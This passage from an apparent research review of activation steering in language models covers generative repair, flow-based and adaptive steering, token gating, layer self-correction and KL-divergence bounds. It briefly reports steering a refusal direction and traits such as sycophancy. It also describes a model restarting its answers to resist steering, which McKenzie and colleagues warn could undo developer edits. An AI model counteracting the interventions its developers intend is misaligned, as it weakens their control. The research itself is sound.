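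Another pair of outputs suggests a loss of relevance that these curves don't measure. Luo and colleagues asked Llama 8B to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards proper nouns and significant dates. Without repair, it listed answer options in the style of a multiple-choice exam. With repair, it invented a history in which the equation joined a list of the world's most difficult problems. The repaired output has far more dates and better sentences, but it doesn't solve the equation. The judge scored the concept and the fluency but not whether the text answered the request.

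Repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. This makes sense if the repair itself does a roughly fixed amount of harm, because weak steering leaves little damage to undo.

Larger generative models did better. For the 1B model, the training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 C^(−0.169)

where C is the amount of computation. Each 60-fold increase in C halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. The average of the concept and fluency scores under strong steering rose as the loss fell. More computation should therefore keep improving the repair, at a steadily rising price.

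### Which parts of a steered state survive

A simple case shows why the curve moves outward and keeps its slope. Suppose natural states along some direction are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the generative model has learned this distribution perfectly. At noise level t, mixtures of natural states and noise have standard deviation √((1−t)²s² + t²). Luo and colleagues' denoising method is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the noise added at the start. In this case, denoising rescales the mixture so that natural states have standard deviation s again.

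Mixing in noise multiplies a steering offset by 1 − t, and denoising multiplies it by s/√((1−t)²s² + t²). The fraction of the offset that survives is therefore

(1−t)s / √((1−t)²s² + t²)

Suppose the steering vector has two components, each one unit long. One lies along a wide direction (s = 1) that carries the concept, and the other lies along a narrow direction (s = 0.1) in which natural states hardly vary. Without repair, steering at α = 1 moves the state one natural standard deviation in the wide direction and ten in the narrow one. Repair shrinks both offsets, so the developer must steer harder to keep a full unit of the concept.

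| Starting noise level t | Fraction kept, wide direction | Fraction kept, narrow direction | Strength needed for one unit of the concept | Narrow offset at that strength, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.025 | 4.12 | 1.0 |

A little noise removes most of the unnatural component and barely weakens the edit, while more noise removes the edit as well. The developer can compensate with a larger α, as Luo and colleagues did in the matched examples. The resulting state is still more natural, because the narrow offset shrinks much more than the wide one. Raising the noise level from 0.5 to 0.8 is not worthwhile, though, because it triples the necessary α for a small further gain in naturalness.

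Adding a lot of noise also removes most of what the prompt contributed, because the surviving fraction applies to everything that distinguishes one natural state from another as well as to steering. In the wide direction, the original state accounts for 94 per cent of the variance after repair at t = 0.2, 50 per cent at t = 0.5 and 6 per cent at t = 0.8, and random noise supplies the rest. Repaired unsteered states still match the natural population perfectly, but each fits its own prompt less well, and stronger steering cannot restore the lost information.

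Real activations seem to lose less than this, since the language model's cross-entropy rose by only 0.051 at t = 0.5. One likely reason is that many coordinates vary together. Rescaling gives each coordinate a variance of 1, but a direction that combines many correlated coordinates can have a much larger spread. Along a direction with spread s = 3, 95 per cent of an offset survives at t = 0.5. If most of the information that later layers use lies in such directions, adding and removing noise loses little of it.

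The example already assumes a perfect generative model, so extra computation cannot remove the slope it shows. If a user wants a concept five standard deviations beyond the natural average, and the developer raises α until that much remains after the repair, the repair removes the side effects but leaves the state five standard deviations out, because the request requires that distance.

### The same repair on protein models

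The closest thing to an independent replication is *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026), which applied the method to ESM-2, a model that predicts amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words. Hinjos and Urcelay steered it to raise or lower the proteins' hydrophobicity (how strongly they repel water), electric charge or instability. In each of 30 rounds, they masked a tenth of the positions, steered the activations there, repaired them at t = 0.7 and had the model predict the masked amino acids.

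The repair worked well on single states. Hinjos and Urcelay used the generative model's error in predicting noise to measure how unusual a state was. This error averaged 0.869 for natural states. The strongest steering raised it to 1.743, and a single repair lowered it to 0.944, undoing over 90 per cent of the increase.

Repair also strengthened the steering. At a moderate steering strength, the difference in hydrophobicity between proteins steered up and proteins steered down was 0.97 with repair and 0.11 without it, and the smaller difference could not be told from chance. In the Gaussian example repair always weakens an edit, so something else must have caused the increase here. Perhaps the noise erased information about the neighbouring amino acids that would otherwise have kept the original ones in place.

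Even without steering, the repair made proteins more hydrophobic, whether their hydrophobicity started out low or high. Without the repair, both groups drifted towards the middle. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the repair pushes states towards the composition that is typical under the generative model. Training may have contributed, since they seem to have trained that model on complete proteins but repaired states at masked positions. In text, too, part of an apparent steering effect could come from the repair, and applying the repair without steering would reveal this.

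The gain in naturalness had disappeared when Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, where the activations were no more typical with repair than without it. A separate program's confidence scores for proper folding also dropped, from 0.37–0.65 to 0.23–0.32, even without steering or repair. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute this drop to the repeated rewriting, because proteins remained foldable when no more than about 15 per cent of positions had changed.

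Language models usually generate each token once, so this problem is less severe for them. But a token chosen from a repaired state becomes part of the context for every later token. Luo and colleagues scored continuations of at most 128 tokens, which are too short to show whether small oddities build up over a long answer.

Extra computation also helped less on the protein model, where the exponent in the scaling formula was about 0.056 instead of 0.169. However, Hinjos and Urcelay consider the range of computation they tried too narrow to establish a scaling law.

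### What a better generative model could fix

Luo and colleagues list three limits of their method. It treats each token separately, it has no information about the clean activation before steering, and it mostly operates at a single layer.

Repairing each token separately can produce states that are natural individually but inconsistent with each other. Suppose two neighbouring tokens always have the same value in a direction with s = 1, perhaps because both encode the language of the text. Repair at t = 0.5 adds independent noise to each, which lowers their correlation from 1 to 0.5. A generative model trained on whole sequences could learn that the two values agree and repair them together, so it seems possible to remove this limit, though doing so would take considerable compute.

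The restriction to one layer can probably be removed too. Luo and colleagues trained a single generative model on all 16 layers of Llama 1B. Its Fréchet distance at the middle layer was 0.66 (lower is better), compared with 0.55 for a similar model specialised in that layer.

Giving the generative model the clean activation would keep the repair from discarding what the prompt contributed. But the most natural state for a given prompt is the one the language model formed by itself, so a repair that aimed for this state would undo the steering. The generative model therefore also needs information about which changes the user wants.

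### Flows towards a described target

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies this knowledge as text. It trains a generative model on activations paired with descriptions such as "Be helpful", so that the model learns a separate distribution for each description. To steer, it runs the denoising process backwards from the clean activation under a description of the current behaviour, which moves the activation part of the way towards noise. It then runs the process forwards under a description of the wanted behaviour. This adds no random noise, so in principle it loses no information about the prompt.

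Suppose neutral and cheerful states are normally distributed with means 0 and 3, both with s = 1, and the generative model is perfect. Going back to noise level t and forward again then moves a state towards the cheerful average by exactly the fraction that Luo and colleagues' repair would have removed. That fraction is 3 per cent at t = 0.2, 29 per cent at t = 0.5 and 76 per cent at t = 0.8, so more noise produces more of the edit, whereas in the repair it leaves less. Each state keeps its own distance from the average throughout.

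At t = 1, the whole population of states matches the cheerful population. If the cheerful states had a standard deviation of 0.5, the map would be h̃ = 3 + 0.5h, which matched both mean and spread in the earlier example. The method cannot overshoot the cheerful population, so it also cannot produce more cheerfulness than the training texts contain.

Shi and colleagues compared this approach with others on three small models. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it had an average trait score of 78 out of 100 across three traits, including evil and sycophancy, compared with 28 for difference-of-means steering. On Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods scored almost the same, at 82 and 81. These averages include only texts that scored above 40 for coherence, so they do not show how many texts each method made incoherent.

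AxBench scores reflect fluency and instruction-following as well as how well the text expresses the concept. On the 7B model, Shi and colleagues' method scored 0.68 out of 2, while difference-of-means steering scored 0.11. When they imposed five requirements on a text at once, their method succeeded 21 per cent of the time on that model, the same rate as without steering. They have not yet tested long texts, long conversations or complex reasoning.

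*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that steered states be natural. Its network also computes a velocity from the current activation and a description of the concept, but is trained for its effect on the output text. Each training example contains a prompt, a concept and a good answer showing the concept, and the network learns to move activations so that the language model assigns that answer a high probability. In practice, it moves each activation in three steps. The total flow time T acts as the steering strength, and training covers values of T between 0.5 and 2.

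This method has the flattest tradeoff curve of these methods. On Gemma 2 9B, the concept score rose steadily as T went from 0.5 to 4, while fluency and instruction-following stayed high. Difference-of-means steering and two other methods collapsed at high strengths. On concepts the network had not seen in training, the overall AxBench score was 1.11 out of 2, compared with 0.32 for difference-of-means steering, even though the latter used a vector fitted to each concept.

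So fluency does not have to fall every time strength increases. But T does not measure how far a state has moved from natural ones. The training answers are fluent texts with an ordinary amount of the concept, and raising T may simply bring the output closer to them. An overall score of 1.11 also does not rule out a decline at concept levels the method has not reached.

The number of steps seems to matter. On Gemma 2 2B, a version that moved the activation in one step scored 0.84, while versions with three and ten steps both scored 1.02. The paths were curved and differed from token to token. This supports the case against steering in straight lines, although these curves came from training on text rather than from a map of natural states.

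### Cleaning the vector instead of the state

Some of the damage that repair undoes might be avoidable. In the Gaussian example, the damage came from the vector's component in the narrow direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove such components before steering. They argue that a difference of means picks up incidental features of the example texts, such as their topic, length or style, and that steering then adds these features along with the concept.

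Their method needs examples of several concepts. For each one it computes a matrix S that records how widely its activations scatter around the common average of all the concepts. It then forms

A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other concepts share. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target varies much more than the others do. Xenos and colleagues keep only the part of the steering vector that lies along these directions, and add it in the usual way.

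They tested the diagnosis by deliberately contaminating the examples. When about 90 per cent of the texts came from one group of topics, the uncleaned vector pointed largely toward those topics (cosine 0.85), and its AxBench score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The cleaned vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.54. Removing the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing the topics, scored 0.58. With ordinary examples on Gemma 2 9B, cleaning raised the score from 0.48 for difference-of-means steering to 0.84.

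Cleaning the vector adds no noise to the activation, so it avoids the information loss that comes with repair. Cleaning cannot help if the clean vector still pushes a state too far, or if the right direction depends on the state. The two approaches could be combined. Neither Xenos and colleagues nor the two groups who worked on flows compared their methods with generative repair.

Comparing published scores across papers would not fill this gap. For difference-of-means steering of Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, Jin and colleagues give an overall score of 0.32 and Xenos and colleagues 0.48, while Xu and colleagues, who introduced SPLIT, measured 1.06. The choice of concepts, layers and strengths evidently affects the score as much as many of the improvements these papers report.

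## The view that the outcome depends on where the state lands

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the region where a steered state lands matters more than its distance from the natural states. Luo and colleagues repair the state before the next layer receives it, but some repair may happen anyway, because every later layer transforms the state again. If those layers return some disturbed states to normal but not others, distance alone does not predict the damage.

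### Pushes that change almost nothing

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, disturbed activations at an early layer of a small language model and measured the change at later layers. They found that small disturbances had almost no effect, called this flat stretch an activation plateau, and suggested that the model might be correcting errors. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe the same pattern between two prompts. As an activation moves gradually from one prompt's state to the other's, the later layers hardly respond for most of the way, except for a sudden switch somewhere in the middle.

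Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that these stable regions emerge during training and have clearer boundaries in larger models. This may be why larger models kept writing sound summaries at strengths where smaller models could not. The plateaus also seem to be specific to natural states. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and found no plateaus around them.

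### Circles through the layers

Finlayson and colleagues mapped such regions by sending whole circles of states through a block of layers. They take an activation x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and form

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0 this is the activation itself, and at 180 degrees it is the exact opposite. All points on the circle have the same length, so any difference in the layers' response comes from direction alone. If f stands for the block of layers, two measurements describe the response:

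growth(θ) = ‖f(γ(θ))‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖

speed(θ) = ‖df(γ(θ))/dθ‖

The block draws neighbouring states together where the speed is low and spreads them apart where it is high, compared with states elsewhere on the circle. A basin is a stretch of low speed with high speed on either side.

Natural activations lay in basins in all three models mapped this way: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In random directions, the speed peaked about 90 degrees from the activation. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation always turns it by less than 90 degrees. A vector as long as the activation turns it by 45 degrees, and one 1.6 times as long turns it by 58. This may be why models tolerate large random disturbances.

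Finlayson and colleagues could tell natural activations from synthetic ones by growth in length, but at the last layer of Qwen this measure did no better than chance. Speed at a single activation did not distinguish the two kinds at all. The best evidence for distinct regions came from circles drawn through two activations. A barrier of high speed usually separated two natural activations, while two synthetic ones usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier told natural pairs from synthetic pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect.

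Finlayson and colleagues also followed synthetic states through the model's layers. At first these states grew in length far too much or shrank, but after more layers their growth approached the natural rate. In one example from Llama, a state with a random direction entered a basin almost immediately, while a state made by shuffling coordinates between natural activations took longer to behave like a natural one. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. The evidence is indirect, because a normal growth rate shows only that later layers have begun to process the state normally, not that a steered state has kept the information from the prompt.

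### Equal distances, opposite outcomes

A toy model with two basins shows why distance can be a poor guide to the outcome. Suppose a state is a single number x, and each layer replaces x with tanh(2x). Over many layers, this moves every negative number towards −0.96 and every positive number towards 0.96. Let these two values be the natural states for English and Chinese, and let steering add a number to an English state.

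| Push | State after steering | Distance to nearest natural state | After one layer | After three layers | After six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.8 | −0.30 | −0.80 | −0.96 (English) |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.96 (Chinese) |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 (Chinese) |
| 4 | 3.04 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 (Chinese) |

Pushes of 0.8 and 1.1 leave the state equally far from a natural one, but the later layers undo the push of 0.8 and complete the push of 1.1. A push of 4 leaves the state much further from a natural one but does no lasting harm.

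The last row is too optimistic for a real model. Later layers add only updates of limited size, as in the proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, so they cannot bring a state back from arbitrarily far away. Finlayson and colleagues ran into the same limit when they first tried straight lines instead of circles, because the layers in some models only added a constant to very long activations. Circles keep the length fixed, which avoids the problem but means the maps don't cover states that steering has made very long.

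### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for refusal from harmful and harmless requests to Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", each token's state lay in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When the model refused to explain how to poison someone, the states lay in the refusal basin, and the shallower basin was in the opposite direction.

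They then steered only the first token of the answer about the sky, far enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states of later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering. The usual method applies a weaker push to every token of the request and the reply. One stronger push had the same effect here, but they report examples rather than a success rate.

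For languages, they averaged activations on Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. States from each language occupied a basin of their own, and the English one was by far the largest. If steering works by crossing a boundary, a fixed strength will fall short for some tokens and overshoot for others. They therefore proposed choosing the strength separately for each token:

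1. Find the basin that contains the unsteered state.
2. Look along the steering direction for other points of minimum speed, up to a maximum strength.
3. Choose the strength that puts the state exactly at the deepest one.
4. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, don't steer, because the output is probably Chinese already.

When there was no second minimum (under 0.5 per cent of cases), they used a fixed strength. They tested the rule on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 of other web text, recording whether the most likely next token was in Chinese characters. They counted punctuation and other neutral tokens as neither.

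| Strength | Wikipedia: non-Chinese (%) | Wikipedia: Chinese (%) | Web: non-Chinese (%) | Web: Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, α = 1 | 17.16 | 59.23 | 18.74 | 58.61 |
| Best fixed strength | 11.18 | 68.07 | 8.18 | 74.81 |
| Chosen by basin | 10.55 | 69.10 | 6.61 | 77.94 |
| Best for each token in hindsight | 4.43 | 79.13 | 3.92 | 82.36 |

On web text, the basin rule produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese ones than a fixed steering strength tuned on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia itself, the changes were 6 and 1.5 per cent. So the basin rule helps most when the text differs from the text used for tuning.

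The hindsight row supports the idea that the right steering strength differs between tokens. But the basin rule achieved only 37 per cent of the possible reduction in non-Chinese tokens on web text, and 9 per cent on Wikipedia. For many tokens, the bottom of the basin is evidently not the best place for the state to land, at least for this purpose.

This test also did not measure fluency. The model could output the wrong Chinese character, and its state could reach the Chinese basin after losing what the English sentence was about. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory and do not claim to settle whether the tradeoff is necessary. If they are right about basins, there should be a range of strengths, between crossing the boundary and overshooting the basin, in which steering harder does little harm. That would suit behaviours with distinct alternatives, such as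 refusing or complying. It would help less with making a model slightly more cheerful, which may require a small movement within one basin. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations to lie on a low-dimensional manifold, so such small movements may still require a map like that of Wurgaft and colleagues.

### A limit on overshooting

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, also choose a strength for every token, but they define the landing place by a population of activations. They collect states from prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and compress them to the directions that account for about 40 per cent of the variation. They then measure how far a state lies from the population's average μ with the Mahalanobis distance

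d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, so a step of a given length counts as a larger distance in directions where the population varies little. The rule uses the largest α that keeps d(h + αv) within the distance that contains 95 per cent of the population. If the line along v never enters this region, the rule uses the closest point on the line. The method steers only at layers where the vector separates the two behaviours well.

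In the earlier example, the cheerful states have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The limit is 1.96 standard deviations, so the rule moves every state to 4.96, wherever it started. Each steered state just passes as typical, but they all have the same value, so their distribution doesn't match that of natural cheerful text. The rule limits overshooting but always overshoots by the maximum allowed. It also moves states that were already cheerful.

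Vogels and colleagues tested the method on open-ended answers from six models, covering refusal, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. On average, it corrected about 55 per cent of the answers that lacked the wanted behaviour, against 32 per cent for a fixed strength of 1 and 27 per cent for 1.5. Its average perplexity was 4.7, against 4.3 and 4.6 for the two fixed strengths. A competing method, MERA, sets the strength by how far a state falls short of a threshold along the steering vector. Its perplexity was 7.7, and it sometimes produced only repeated fragments.

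These results don't isolate the benefit of adapting to the input, because nobody tuned the fixed strength. On Gemma 2 2B, the average strength under the new rule was about three times the fixed strength for hallucination and four times for rewards, so some of the gain may come from steering harder. On refusal, a fixed strength of 1 was effective. It corrected 84 per cent of answers and had lower perplexity than the new rule, which corrected 86 per cent.

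### Steering only some of the tokens

Many tokens need no steering at all. A model steered away from toxic language also has its activations altered while it answers questions about genetics. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method known as DSAS, put a gate on each steered layer to prevent this:

h ← h + g(h)αv

The gate g(h) is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the state is to come from toxic text, made by a simple classifier trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. In the toy model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the harm from weak steering is proportional to the square of its strength, so a gate of 0.1 on a harmless token would cut the harm there by 99 per cent.

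They compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 per cent.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered (%) | Difference of means (%) | Difference of means with gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

The gate also improved two other steering methods. But Wikipedia and MMLU contain mostly text on which the gate should stay nearly shut, so the test measures harm on text that didn't need steering. It doesn't measure the quality of the detoxified answers.

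Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, with and without a gate. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with ungated steering began to write about computer code, while the gated version continued the tale. Given a sentence about a monkey that eats bananas, which did call for steering, the gated version avoided the fruit but still produced damaged text, writing that the monkey "lives in the file".

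A gate can help even if it selects tokens at random. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p, a method they call Stochastic Token Steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, p = 0.5 kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, while steering towards fear or sadness needed p = 0.7 to keep over 75 per cent of the effect. On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose as they steered more tokens.

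This is surprising if harm grows with the square of the strength. Steering half the tokens twice as hard would then give the same total push but twice the total harm, so weak steering of every token should be better. The effect on toxicity had probably nearly reached its ceiling, so steering more tokens added harm without much benefit. For fear, however, sparse steering was much less effective. On Gemma, the gain in fear was 0.11 at p = 0.5 and 0.25 at p = 0.9. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rose as p fell.

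In all their runs, they also restored each activation's original length, capped its component along the steering vector and penalised repeated words. In a test on Gemma, these measures together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30, so preventing overshoot probably mattered at least as much as leaving tokens out. They suggest random selection as a control for methods that choose tokens deliberately. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not compare their classifier with random selection, so it is unclear how much of their gain comes from choosing the right tokens.

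### When the correction undoes the edit

In the toy model with two basins, the process that rescues a state can also return it to English. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar between neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the layer below added. The cosine between their updates averaged about −0.2, whereas for random vectors of 4,096 numbers it would almost always be within 0.05 of zero. Doubling one layer's update made the next layer counteract it more strongly.

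The reversal affects only some components of an update. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change δ in a layer's input alters the layer's update. The layer turns the change into δ + Jδ, which equals (1 + λ)δ when J multiplies δ by λ. Patrawala and colleagues used a symmetrised version of J and found that the strongest components of an update clustered around λ = −1, where the next layer cancels a component completely, and λ = 0.5, where it enlarges the component by half.

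The next layer could either cancel a steering vector or leave it alone. They suggest that developers need extreme strengths to overwhelm this cancellation, which weakens once a layer's update exceeds about twice its normal size. They have not tested this explanation on steering, and they have not tested their proposal to steer along directions that the next layer leaves alone. If they are right, part of the tradeoff comes from the cancellation, because raising α to overcome it also enlarges every unwanted component that the next layer does not cancel.

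Ideally, the correction would remove stray disturbances and spare real concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by turning activations at layer 2 until the state near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They compared pushes along one concept's direction with pushes along a mixture of two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two parts of a mixed push, each as a fraction of what that direction would need alone. The change reaches the set amount when

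s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

When p = 2, the model's response depends only on the overall size of the push. With a larger p, the model responds more readily to a single concept than to a mixture. The median p was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions, and 2.02 both for random directions and for differences between unrelated texts. Concepts gave values above 2 in all six models tested.

The preference is real but small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one concept to have the same effect. The true figure may be higher, because difference-of-means vectors only approximate the directions a model uses. In a toy network with known concepts, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12 to 15 per cent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus may be unrelated to individual concepts and could arise because later layers return all slightly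 disturbed states to the activation manifold. In that case, the correction could not leave a small edit intact.

A model can also resist steering through the text it writes, by breaking off and returning to its subject. McKenzie and colleagues observed this in Llama 3.3 70B when they asked it to explain everyday and technical matters while steering it towards unrelated topics. The model restarted in 7.4 per cent of answers, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Without steering, it never restarted in 7,892 trials. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because stronger steering left the model repeating itself. Recovery was also incomplete. When steered towards body positions, the model abandoned an explanation of probability based on standing and sitting, but its second attempt brought in a law of optics.

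The model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the altered activations, because reading the off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted more often than the steered model and succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, its continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after its own correction. Its own words may have been a better reminder of the task, or the correction may have set off some further internal process.

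An instruction to stop and get back on track when going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so the same behaviour could undo an edit its developers want. On a tradeoff curve, such a recovery would appear as more relevant text with less of the concept, which moves the model back along the curve without improving the tradeoff.

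## How large a departure does a given change in behaviour require?

Curved paths, generative repair and adaptive strengths can all reduce how far a steered model departs from its natural behaviour, but none can eliminate the departure. If a model used to be cheerful in one answer in a hundred and is now cheerful in half of them, the distribution of its answers has changed, whatever happened to its activations. The smallest possible change is easy to calculate and doesn't require any bad text.

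### The least possible change in the output

Let p(x) be the probability that the unsteered model writes the complete text x, and p(C) the total probability of texts with the wanted behaviour C. Suppose a steered model q shows the behaviour with frequency r. The KL divergence between the two models then splits into parts:

KL(q‖p) = r log[r/p(C)] + (1 − r) log[(1 − r)/(1 − p(C))] + r K₁ + (1 − r) K₀

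K₁ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over texts with the behaviour, and K₀ is the same for texts without it. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if steering does not change the relative probabilities within each group. The total divergence is therefore smallest when steering only reweights the original model's outputs, multiplying the probability of every text with the behaviour by r/p(C) and that of every other text by (1 − r)/(1 − p(C)). If every output must have the behaviour, this minimum is −log p(C).

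As an illustration, take a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of unsteered texts:

| Frequency after steering | Texts with the behaviour become likelier by | Least KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 times | 0.004 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.14 |
| 50% | 50 times | 1.61 |
| 90% | 90 times | 3.82 |
| 100% | 100 times | 4.61 |

These costs are for a whole text. Spread over 100 tokens, 4.61 nats is less than 0.05 nats per token.

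The required departure also depends on the prompt. Suppose the model answers 95 per cent of requests for a birthday greeting cheerfully, but only 0.1 per cent of requests for a funeral notice. Making every answer cheerful requires a departure of 0.05 nats for the greeting and 6.91 for the notice, an average of 3.48 if the two requests are equally common. The departure would be only 0.74 nats if the steered model could ignore the request and write greetings for nearly everyone, so the difference comes from keeping each answer on the subject requested.

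Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use a more general theorem, which covers several requirements at once, such as that every text is about sport and half of them mention a woman. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on score a text on each requirement, the closest distribution to p is, exactly or as a limit,

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

with the λs chosen to give the required averages. Any other distribution q that meets the requirements satisfies

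KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The last term is the unavoidable departure, and the term before it is the extra departure that a better method could avoid. If a method made every text cheerful with a departure of 20 nats when 4.61 would be enough, 15.39 nats would be avoidable. This holds for any method, because the derivation doesn't depend on how q was produced. Unlike the restoration theorem of Freirich and colleagues, it also doesn't require information to be lost.

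### Different texts, not worse ones

Sampling from the unsteered model and keeping only the suitable texts, as in the earlier example of cheerful answers, produces exactly the minimum departure. If 1 per cent of the model's texts are suitable, it takes 100 attempts on average to get one. The kept texts can be fully fluent even though the distribution has moved by 4.61 nats.

Selection could still favour bad texts if the behaviour is common among them, but it makes no text more than 1/p(C) times as likely as before. If p(C) is 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of ordinary outputs are garbled, at most 10 per cent of the selected ones can be. A developer who wants no garbled outputs can also select for fluency, which requires a departure of −log p(C and fluent). If only a tenth of the texts with the behaviour were fluent, the departure would grow from 4.61 to 6.91 nats. The behaviour and fluency are therefore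 incompatible only if no fluent text shows the behaviour.

The theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues uses cross-entropy on ordinary text, which corresponds to KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(p‖q). Raising the behaviour from 1 to 50 per cent then requires a divergence of at least 0.64 nats, and raising it to 99 per cent requires at least 4.50. Raising it to 100 per cent makes the divergence infinite, because the steered model gives no probability to most ordinary texts, although the selected texts are the same good texts as before.

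Fluent text can also come from a distribution that has moved much further from the original model's than necessary. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to meet 17 separate requirements, such as including a particular word, covering a topic or sounding positive. When they rewarded only the requirement, the model wrote phrases like "performance performance performance". When they also rewarded text for being probable under the original model, the model trained on one of the requirements produced the same sentence about supporting journalism in all 10,000 samples. The sentence is readable, but the loss of nearly all variety increases the KL divergence from the original model.

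Khalifa and colleagues' own method trains the model to imitate the reweighted distribution. Of the methods they compared, it stayed closest to the original model and wrote the most varied text, but some outputs still failed the requirement. In one test, the original model wrote biographies, 7.4 per cent of which were about women. They aimed for 50 per cent and reached about 36 per cent. The smallest departure from the original model that would achieve 50 per cent is only 0.65 nats. They say the difficulty is in getting a model that writes one token at a time to approximate the ideal distribution.

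### Why a steering vector falls short of the ideal

To reweight whole texts one token at a time, the model would have to choose each next token y with probability

q(y | text so far) = p(y | text so far) × P(C | text so far, y) / P(C | text so far)

The last factor is how much y raises the chance that the finished text will have the behaviour. Suppose the text must mention Paris at least once, and the chance that it will is currently 1 per cent. Writing "Paris" raises that chance to 100 per cent, so the word becomes 100 times as likely. Once it has appeared, every continuation meets the requirement, so the factor is 1 for every token and the model should write as usual. A fixed steering vector keeps pushing even then, which may be one reason strongly steered models repeat themselves.

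In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector to the last activation before the model computes its token probabilities, and they allow a different vector at each position in the answer. They point out that this is generally still not enough to reach the ideal distribution, which may need a separate adjustment for every token in the vocabulary after every possible beginning of the answer. Each vector has only a few thousand numbers and stays the same whatever the model has written so far.

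Their method searches for vectors that raise a reward, here the score from a model of human preferences, and penalises the KL divergence, which they estimate with a quadratic formula like that of Wang and colleagues. On 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, they measured the following:

| Method | Best reward found | KL divergence of final vectors (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the KL-based penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
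| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 304 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | not measured |

The first three methods reached similar rewards at very different divergences, so a large part of the departure was avoidable. Picking the best of 256 unsteered answers can make an answer at most 256 times as likely, so its divergence is at most log 256, or 5.55 nats. But the table doesn't show a tradeoff curve, because the rewards are for the best answer found at any point in the search, while the divergences are for the final vectors, measured on text that the unsteered model had begun. Entesari and colleagues also warn that their approximation holds only for small vectors.

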